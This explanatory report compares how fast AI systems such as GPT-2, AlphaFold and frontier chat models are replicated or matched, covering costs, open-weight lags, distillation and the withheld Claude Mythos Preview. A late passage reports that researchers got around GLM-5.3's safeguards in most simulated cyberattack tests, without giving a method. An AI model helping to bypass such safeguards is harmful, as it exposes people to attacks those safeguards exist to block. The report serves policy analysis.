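Other publications give readers working code with an explanation. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, released nanoGPT, a short program for training GPT-2-style models, and a four-hour video in which he writes such a program from scratch. By default, nanoGPT trains on OpenWebText, which Gokaslan and Cohen made for their replication as a public substitute for OpenAI's dataset. Karpathy's later project, nanochat, covers every stage of making a small chatbot. Willison writes in *nanochat* that the project has about 8,000 lines of code and can produce, for about $100, a model that can hold a simple conversation.

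These materials spread skill more widely than any one replication does, because each new team can start where the last one finished. Cottier found the same pattern among the GPT-3-like models. OpenAI never explained the software it used to divide GPT-3's training among many chips. NVIDIA developed its own approach and published the code, which Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience (the group behind BLOOM) and the Israeli company AI21 Labs then used.

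### What it costs to rebuild GPT-2 now

This shared work and better hardware have greatly reduced the cost of rebuilding GPT-2. The figures below are for models about as capable as the largest GPT-2 and include only the successful training run.

| Date | Who trained it | Approximate compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy, with a program called llm.c | $672 |
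| October 2025 | nanochat | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | $40 |

The first figure and the one for January 2026 come from *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), which calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or roughly 2.5 a year. Karpathy judged whether a model had matched GPT-2 by its average result on 22 tests. The March figure assumes the same rental price of $24 an hour for eight H100 chips and a training time of 1.65 hours, which RepoPilot lists as the record on March 14. The earlier replications used other tests, so the costs aren't exactly comparable.

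Karpathy credits newer chips, faster software, better algorithms and cleaner data for the savings. Many of the algorithmic improvements came from the public competition to train a small GPT-2 quickly, described in the previous section. Most of the early records in that competition used or adapted ideas from published research. By March 2026 training was 31 times as fast, and ideas taken directly from published research accounted for a factor of 6.7. Published methods can therefore make a model much cheaper to replicate even when they have nothing to do with that model.

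Other costs have not fallen as far. The $73 doesn't cover the many hours of experiments that led to the run, although anyone can now copy the result for free. Karpathy tried many ideas on smaller models that train in about five minutes, and most but not all of the ideas that worked there also worked on the larger model. He had to check the important settings at full size, which is affordable only when each run is cheap.

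## Rebuilding AlphaFold from papers

AlphaFold, a series of programs from Google DeepMind, costs much less to train than a leading language model, so money is less of an obstacle to rebuilding it from a paper. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Much of its training data comes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists have worked out over 70 years.

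DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, also initially disclosed less about each new system. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights with the paper, but at first published only the method for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic has published results for its newest system, IsoDDE, without the method.

### AlphaFold 2: an outline, then the weights

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results on November 30, 2020, at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that other scientists have determined but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined its approach in a talk and a short summary, but didn't publish the full method and code until July 15, 2021.

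In the meantime, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to get similar results using the ideas DeepMind had outlined. In mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement, they posted a preprint about a program called RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, it did better than every entry except AlphaFold 2, which was still clearly more accurate. Baker's laboratory, which had come second in the contest, was one of the strongest teams in the field, and it took that long to close most of the gap with AlphaFold 2.

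In July, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it, but not the training code or the processed training data. People could run predictions immediately, but anyone who wanted to train a new version had to rebuild the missing parts. A large group led from Columbia University did this over the following year or so, and *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes the work.

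OpenFold's final training took about 50,000 chip-hours on 44 A100s, or about seven weeks of continuous running. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100,000. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt training data, reports that OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 on 90 test structures, compared with AlphaFold 2's 74.6.

The AlphaFold 2 paper was unclear in places. The model compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that evolved together are probably close together in the folded shape. Starting from the same database as DeepMind, the OpenFold team got 270,262 sets of related sequences for one part of the training data, while DeepMind had reported 355,993. The team suspected that it had misread an ambiguous description of the filtering. Its model was still about as accurate as the original.

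Unstable training caused more trouble. DeepMind's procedure caps the main measure of error for every protein in 90 percent of the training batches. Early in training, the errors are so large that the model learns very little from a capped batch. In one set of five runs, two improved quickly, two improved late and one never did. The team then capped the error for about 90 percent of the proteins within each batch instead, and all 15 runs with this change improved quickly. It couldn't determine whether the original problem came from a mistake in its own code or from DeepMind's algorithm.

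The OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's weights to make some of its training data, so OpenFold was not a strict replication. The team had AlphaFold 2 predict structures for 270,262 sets of sequences, then trained OpenFold on those predictions and on structures determined in the laboratory. DeepMind had to train a preliminary model to make its own predictions for training. Without the weights, the OpenFold team would have had to do the same, at a cost that *OpenProteinSet* calls prohibitive.

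Ahdritz and colleagues also found that the design worked fairly well with surprisingly little data and computing. OpenFold reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 3 percent of its training time. Trained on only 1,000 proteins, it scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 proteins, had a median score of 0.62 when it was the best system in the 2018 contest. The tests used different proteins, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the design, which is the part a paper conveys best.

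### AlphaFold 3: pseudocode and a website

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. The paper appeared in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, with detailed pseudocode but no code or weights. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 on a free website for noncommercial work, but they were limited to ten predictions a day and a short list of small molecules, so they couldn't try it on newly designed drugs.

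Some researchers objected immediately. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* reports that Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He and others wrote to the journal that turning the pseudocode into a program with similar performance would take "months of effort". *Nature*'s editor replied that the journal sometimes accepts pseudocode instead of code, and that it considers biosecurity among other factors.

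That same month, DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months. It did so on November 11, and later noted the code's release in an *Addendum* to the AlphaFold 3 paper. Academics had to apply for the weights, companies still couldn't use them, and DeepMind didn't release the training code.

Several teams had started rebuilding the model by then, and two had already released working versions.

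| Date | Model and team | What the team released | Reported accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 30, 2024 | HelixFold3 (Baidu) | Code and weights for noncommercial use | Close, except for complexes of several proteins |
| September 9, 2024 | Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) | Weights and code for running it; website open to companies | 77% against 76% on a test of small molecules |
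| November 2024 | Boltz-1 (MIT) | Weights, training code and data for any use | Similar overall, slightly lower on average |
| January 2025 | Protenix (ByteDance) | Weights, code and the process for preparing training data | Among the best on several tests |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenFold3, first preview (OpenFold Consortium) | Weights and code for any use | Equal on single RNA molecules, not yet on everything |
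| February 5, 2026 | Protenix-v1 (ByteDance) | Weights and code for any use | Higher on several tests |
| March 13, 2026 | OpenFold3, second preview | Weights, code and all training data | Close, but lower on antibodies |

*Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024) describes Baidu's version of AlphaFold 3. The report came out less than four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

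Chai Discovery, a startup whose investors include OpenAI, built Chai-1 in "a few months of intense work," according to its *Introducing Chai-1* (2024). At first only noncommercial users could download the weights, but companies could use the model for free on the website, even to develop drugs. Companies therefore waited about four months for a substitute for AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery later allowed commercial use of the weights too.

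Two MIT graduate students, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, led the work on Boltz-1. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that the work took four months. If those were the last four months before Boltz-1's release, they started about two months after the AlphaFold 3 paper came out. The project's funders included the US National Science Foundation and a US defense agency.

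Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, estimate that training Boltz-1 took about a quarter of the computing time DeepMind needed for AlphaFold 3. On 541 test structures, AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate on average, probably because it handled RNA and DNA better. For contacts between proteins, and between proteins and small molecules, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

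The replicators sometimes improved on the original. All these models can produce physically impossible structures, such as ones with two atoms in almost the same place. About 58 percent of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed a set of physical checks, compared with 43 percent of Boltz-1's. Wohlwend and colleagues then added a step to Boltz-1 that corrects these errors while the model builds a structure, and 97 percent of its predictions passed.

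### Training a new version

A drug company that wants to adapt the model to its own data may need the training code as well as the weights. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes five drug companies that are training OpenFold3 together without showing one another their data. Only about 2 percent of the public structures include a drug-like molecule, while each company has 4,000 to 8,000 such structures of its own.

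The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* calls its March 2026 release the only version of AlphaFold 3 that nearly matches the original and that others can reproduce and train from scratch. The release came 22 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The claim depends on how closely a model must match AlphaFold 3 and how much data a team must release, because the MIT group had published Boltz-1's training code and data in 2024, and ByteDance had released its process for preparing training data in January 2025. OpenFold3's training data was much more extensive, with predicted structures for about 13 million protein sequences.

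The team again used AlphaFold 2's weights to make that data. It predicted two structures for each sequence and kept the one with the higher confidence score. The team then trained OpenFold3 on 256 H100 chips, with computing time from organizations including the drug company Novo Nordisk and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The 22 months therefore include the time spent organizing a large consortium and generating the data, as well as understanding the method.

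### What the pseudocode didn't settle

Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that some of the tricks behind AlphaFold 3 are known only to its creators. These tricks include technical settings for parts of the calculation, which don't appear in the paper's supplement or the released code. His team did its best to match the original but knew that some differences remained.

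The data was one of the biggest difficulties in building Boltz-1. Scientists have added to the Protein Data Bank for decades, and its records are often inconsistent or ambiguous. Wohlwend told MIT News that he had spent many long nights on them and that much of the work was "pure domain knowledge", with no shortcuts. DeepMind could describe its rules for cleaning the records, but a newcomer still had to learn enough structural biology to recognize when a rule had given a wrong result.

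The Boltz-1 team also distrusted parts of the pseudocode. In one component, each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, which can make a model harder to train. Readers can't easily tell whether a choice like this is deliberate or a misprint. The team tried the more usual arrangement on a smaller model, found that it worked better and kept it. It lacked the resources to test each change at full size.

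Some of the problems were the replicators' own mistakes. In the first preview of OpenFold3, one part of the program multiplied the labels of two protein chains instead of checking whether they matched. Another part lacked a filter for poor-quality reference structures. The team fixed these errors but also trained the second preview for longer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the fixes. The mistakes occurred even though DeepMind's code for running AlphaFold 3 had been public for almost a year before the first preview.

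### Where AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

The largest gap was in predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, or antigen, which matters for designing antibody drugs. The immune system produces new antibodies within weeks, so their most important regions lack the long evolutionary history that helps these models predict other proteins. The 2026 review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicted 47.9 percent of antibody–antigen complexes acceptably on the FoldBench test, well ahead of the other models in that comparison.

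A user can run these models many times from different random starting points and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score. The OpenFold3 Team ran them up to 1,000 times on each complex in AlphaFold 3's original antibody test. OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 came much closer to AlphaFold 3 than earlier versions had, but AlphaFold 3 still gained more from the extra runs.

For proteins bound to small molecules, OpenFold3 came closer to AlphaFold 3 in generating good structures than in identifying them. It trailed by more when its own ranking determined which prediction was used than when the researchers picked the best one by comparing the predictions with the correct structure. A team could therefore reproduce most of AlphaFold 3's ability to generate structures and still have a less useful tool, since in practice nobody knows the correct structure beforehand.

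The replicators disagree about whether anyone has fully caught up. ByteDance's PyPI page, *Protenix*, describes Protenix-v1 as the first fully open model to beat AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests while matching its data cutoff, model size and computing budget. A month later, the OpenFold3 Team wrote that no reproduction had matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. Both statements could be true, because a model can win on most tests and still be worse with antibodies. But each team was judging its own model against competitors.

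### IsoDDE: results without a method

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a private system for designing drugs. The company reported that, on 334 antibody–antigen complexes unlike those in the system's training data, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. It also reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest small-molecule test. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE to check these figures.

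Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report on IsoDDE but disclosed very little about how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold work at Columbia, called IsoDDE an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but added that "we know nothing of the details". He was particularly impressed by its accuracy on molecules very different from its training data and suspected that the company had done something new.

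Outsiders also didn't know how much of the improvement came from data they couldn't get. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structural data. Corso, who by then led a nonprofit developing the Boltz models, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still making progress with public data. Isomorphic's president said only that the system combined computing power, data and algorithms, and that the company's models were "profoundly different" from others.

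A fuller paper wouldn't have let outsiders match the improvement if it came from private data, though a few pages might have been enough if it came from a new algorithm. Developers who don't know which they're missing have to decide whether to look for more data or better ideas.

### OpenDDE's claim to have caught up

In July 2026, Aureka AI Research released the weights and training code for OpenDDE and permitted commercial use. The preprint, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), claims "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in predicting how molecules fit together. Aureka mainly made an AlphaFold 3-style model larger and trained it for longer. It also added a stage that refines the model's representation of smaller parts of each molecule before the model places the atoms.

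Training took about 414,000 hours of chip time, roughly eight times as much as OpenFold's final training. At the same illustrative price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $830,000, which a startup or a large university group could easily afford. Preparing the data used another 80 chips for five weeks.

Aureka tested OpenDDE and earlier open models on 164 newly published structures of antibodies and their targets. The table shows how often each model's chosen prediction was at least acceptable.

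| Model | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 (apparently the first preview) | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

Boltz-1 and Chai-1 came close to AlphaFold 3 on general tests in 2024 but did poorly on antibodies. OpenDDE scored 70 percent on the antibody part of FoldBench, compared with 47.9 percent for AlphaFold 3 in the earlier review, though the two tests may not have used exactly the same procedure. If the result holds up, open developers took about two years to pass AlphaFold 3 on the task where they had trailed it most.

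The claim to have matched IsoDDE is weaker. In the preprint's discussion of training scale, Aureka writes that OpenDDE narrowed the gap with IsoDDE but didn't close it. Aureka limits the comparison to how proteins fit together, especially antibodies and their targets. It doesn't claim that OpenDDE is good at placing small molecules or estimating how strongly they bind, which are among IsoDDE's main achievements. Aureka also says it can't tell which of its choices match anything Isomorphic did.

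Nobody outside the project seems to have tested the claim broadly. *Open reproductions of frontier drug-design engines* (2026), from the anonymous website BioAtlas, pointed this out in July, though it is not a strong source. By September, other researchers were citing OpenDDE, for example in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026). Aureka has released the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can check OpenDDE's antibody scores, but only Isomorphic can run IsoDDE on the same structures.

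### Comparing the waits

| Original system | What outsiders had | Later system | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (November 2020) | Results and an outline | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | 6.5 months |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Paper and pseudocode | HelixFold3 and Chai-1 | 4 months |
| | | Boltz-1, with training code and data | 6 months |
| | | OpenFold3, second preview, with much fuller data | 22 months |
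| IsoDDE (February 2026) | Results only | OpenDDE, for antibodies only | About 5 months |

The waits don't get steadily longer as the developer discloses less, and the same was true of the language models. The later systems can't be compared directly because OpenDDE matches at most part of IsoDDE, while Boltz-1 came close to AlphaFold 3 on most of its tasks.

Existing open work probably shortened the later waits. Boltz-1's training data included structures that the OpenFold team had predicted, and ByteDance reused several of OpenFold's software components. Aureka used data and methods from Protenix and OpenFold3. It spent five weeks preparing data and seven weeks training the model, so if it started only after IsoDDE's announcement, it had about two months for everything else. It had probably begun some of the work earlier, in which case the five-month wait does not measure how long a team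 needs to rebuild a system from its results alone.

Public data also made AlphaFold unusually easy to replicate. Without the Protein Data Bank, replicators would have had to pay for laboratory work that took thousands of biologists decades. They could also use AlphaFold 2's released weights to produce millions of extra training examples cheaply. A developer that withholds a new model may therefore still help rivals replicate it if it has released the weights of an older one.

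Money and demand also affected how soon teams tried to rebuild the models. The ban on commercial use of AlphaFold 3 gave drug companies, investors and cloud providers a reason to pay for a substitute, and MIT News describes a "global race" to build one. Fewer teams tried to rebuild AlphaFold 2 after July 2021 because most people could use the original. With less demand for a substitute, AlphaFold 3's pseudocode might have gone unused for much longer.

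DeepMind's promise to release AlphaFold 3's code probably discouraged some attempts to rebuild the model, since an academic who only wanted to run it could wait six months instead. But the promise offered nothing to companies, and most of the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 eventually let companies use their versions.

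## Measured gaps between open-weight and closed models

The waits for AlphaFold and GPT-3 each measure how long it took people to rebuild one famous system. Several research groups have instead compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on many tests, and asked how long ago closed models were equally good. This comparison measures how long people wait for a substitute they can download, whether or not anyone copied a particular model.

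### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has used the index twice to estimate the average gap. It also keeps a version for cybersecurity, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used for the same purpose in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests, and published a comparison that July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

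Independent researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Nine were public, so developers could see the questions, and eight were private. The researchers divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching a step and an open-weight model doing so. This gave them about 110 delays.

| Who measured it | Tests | Period or models | Lag |
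|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Two open-weight models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Independent researchers | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
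| Independent researchers | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from how one decides when one model has caught up with another. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

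Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured gap depends on the rule used to calculate it. The model came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on the index, slightly above GPT-5 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By then, GPT-5 was more than eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old.

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that the gap has grown. Epoch AI calculated the earlier figure differently, by drawing one line for the best open-weight models and another for the best closed ones and measuring the distance between them at each score. The 90 percent confidence interval for that figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure. The independent researchers found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has widened since on both public and private benchmarks. In cybersecurity, however,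 AISI found a smaller gap in 2026 than in 2025.

The two recent cybersecurity figures are closer than they look because they measure the lag differently. The top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Those two models were six to seven months old when Epoch made the comparison in October. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, about five months after GPT-5.4. AISI measures the time between releases, so its method would give a lag of about five months here too. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

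AISI's own range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second kind, a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network without help. The main example has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

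The largest difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks, probably because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to tests they can see. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. The private figure may therefore be the better guide for practical work, but it has problems too. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

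Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so it is a mistake to apply a single set to every model. An old test can't show a gap once nearly every model gets it right, and a new one may measure skills that open-weight developers have only begun to work on. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

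### What the lags measure

None of these figures isolates the effect of withholding weights. The leading closed developers now withhold much of their methods too, so the lag reflects both, as well as differences in computing power. Open-weight models would probably follow sooner if closed developers published full papers, but there is no recent group of leading models with published methods and private weights to use as a comparison.

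The lag also depends on who chooses to release weights. Meta used to release the weights of its best models, but it offered Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through its own servers. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's general index, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. Releasing its weights would have closed nearly half of the average eight-point gap without anyone learning to build a better model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently moved toward closed models.

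All the measurements start when the public can first use a closed model, though its developer may have had it for much longer. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, report that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 in 16 months counting from GPT-4's release, or about 23 months counting from the end of that training. Buck and Anders also say that OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months. Open-weight developers also have their models before the public does, so a fair comparison would need internal dates from both sides.

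Competition has since shortened these private leads. Buck and Anders think companies now usually release models soon after they finish testing them. Buck guesses that everything he could learn by working inside a leading company would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is one well-connected researcher's estimate of the information's value for AI safety, not its value to a rival. He expects the lead to grow again if a company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its competitors.

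### Learning from a model's answers

Epoch AI guesses that distillation, or training on a hosted model's answers, can cut the computing needed to reach a given level of general ability several-fold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one part of the process. DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller Qwen models is better documented. The table gives the share of problems each model solved. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text.

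| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these student models kept most of R1's ability, while the smallest lost more than half. DeepSeek could train them on R1's full reasoning, but when a developer hides the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, a rival may have only the final answers to train on.

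Distilling a model doesn't take an enormous amount of text. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. But a distilled model may do well on the kinds of problems in its training data and badly on others. Developers also still have to do for themselves much of the trial-and-error training behind good reasoning models.

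On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

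Distillation's contribution is harder to establish. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and only the companies know what they trained on.

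If distillation is important, open-weight developers are further behind in knowing how to build such models than the measured lag indicates. Buck and Anders make this point in a footnote.

### Staff, gossip and independent discovery

People who change companies take know-how with them, including the kind that is hard to write down. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes leading laboratories hiring from the same small pool. Google lost two prominent researchers in a single month. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued the company, alleging that it extracted confidential information from job candidates.

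Most of these moves are between American companies that keep their best models closed. They help explain why the leaders stay close to one another, but they explain less about how Chinese open-weight developers keep up. Epoch AI points out that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and that most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Researchers have also moved from leading companies to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to France's Mistral.

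Information also spreads between companies without anyone changing jobs. Buck says that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important trade secrets, and that he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. Some secrets apparently last longer than the company realizes, though. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the kind of reinforcement learning behind o1.

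Rivals sometimes make the same discovery without a leak. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. Other discoveries spread because somebody shows they are possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's running record, which others soon matched. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing. To prevent this, a developer would have to hide the result as well as the method, which is difficult for a company with a product to sell.

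### Compute or knowledge?

Epoch AI doubts that all these routes together can make up for having a tenth as much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both adopt the same improvement, the gap remains tenfold. Large companies also benefit from copying, since they read the papers that small ones publish and can inspect their open weights.

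Copying also takes time. A company would rarely understand a new method on the day a rival released a model, and even then it might need three months for a training run, during which the rival would move further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they have to do most of the research themselves despite what they learn from others.

Distillation is the exception because it mostly helps the company that is behind. Epoch thinks it shrinks the gap by a factor of several but probably doesn't close it.

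Anthropic has since emphasized methods more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He said public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

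Uncertainty about how much compute was used to train Claude models makes it harder to know how large the compute gap is. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. A Claude model trained with just under 10^26 operations would have used about 17 times as many, while one trained with 3 × 10^25 would have used about five times as many.

Kaplan's account and Epoch's are more compatible than they first seem. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch says that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A company with more chips can test more ideas, so it finds better methods sooner. A published method gives a poorer rival the result of those experiments without having to pay for them. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that methods need protection, at least against rivals who can already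 pay for a training run.

A rough calculation shows how the two could combine. Suppose a rival knows all the current methods but has a tenth of the compute needed to match the best model. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, the rival must wait about 27 months. If its own compute also grows fourfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the wait falls to about 11 months. If distillation also cuts the compute needed to a third, the wait falls to about six months.

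That is within the range of the measured lags, though the agreement could be a coincidence. Tuning models to public tests or overestimating the leaders' compute would also make the lag look shorter. But the calculation shows that a short lag is compatible with a large chip shortage. The shortage may persist. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

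### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent test of withholding is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic withheld even ordinary hosted access. It provided the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

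In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos’ ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Ho couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them.

Mythos Preview's lead over other closed developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and AISI counts both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A few weeks is too little time to train such a model in response to an announcement, so OpenAI must have been working on it already. In June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a hosted model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

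An open-weight model took about four months. These are the scores on Epoch's cyber index that Mantell and Stewart report.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organizations | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Customers, through OpenAI's servers | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone with suitable hardware | 160 |

In July, AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its GLM-5.2 results whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. GLM-5.3 largely repeated it a month later. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

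Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3, but outside testers also found the model unusually capable. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but rated it well below the best closed American models.

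Withholding the weights instead of publishing them in April delayed people who needed an unrestricted model by about four months. The delay was shorter for anyone who could get what they wanted from GPT-5.5 despite its safeguards.

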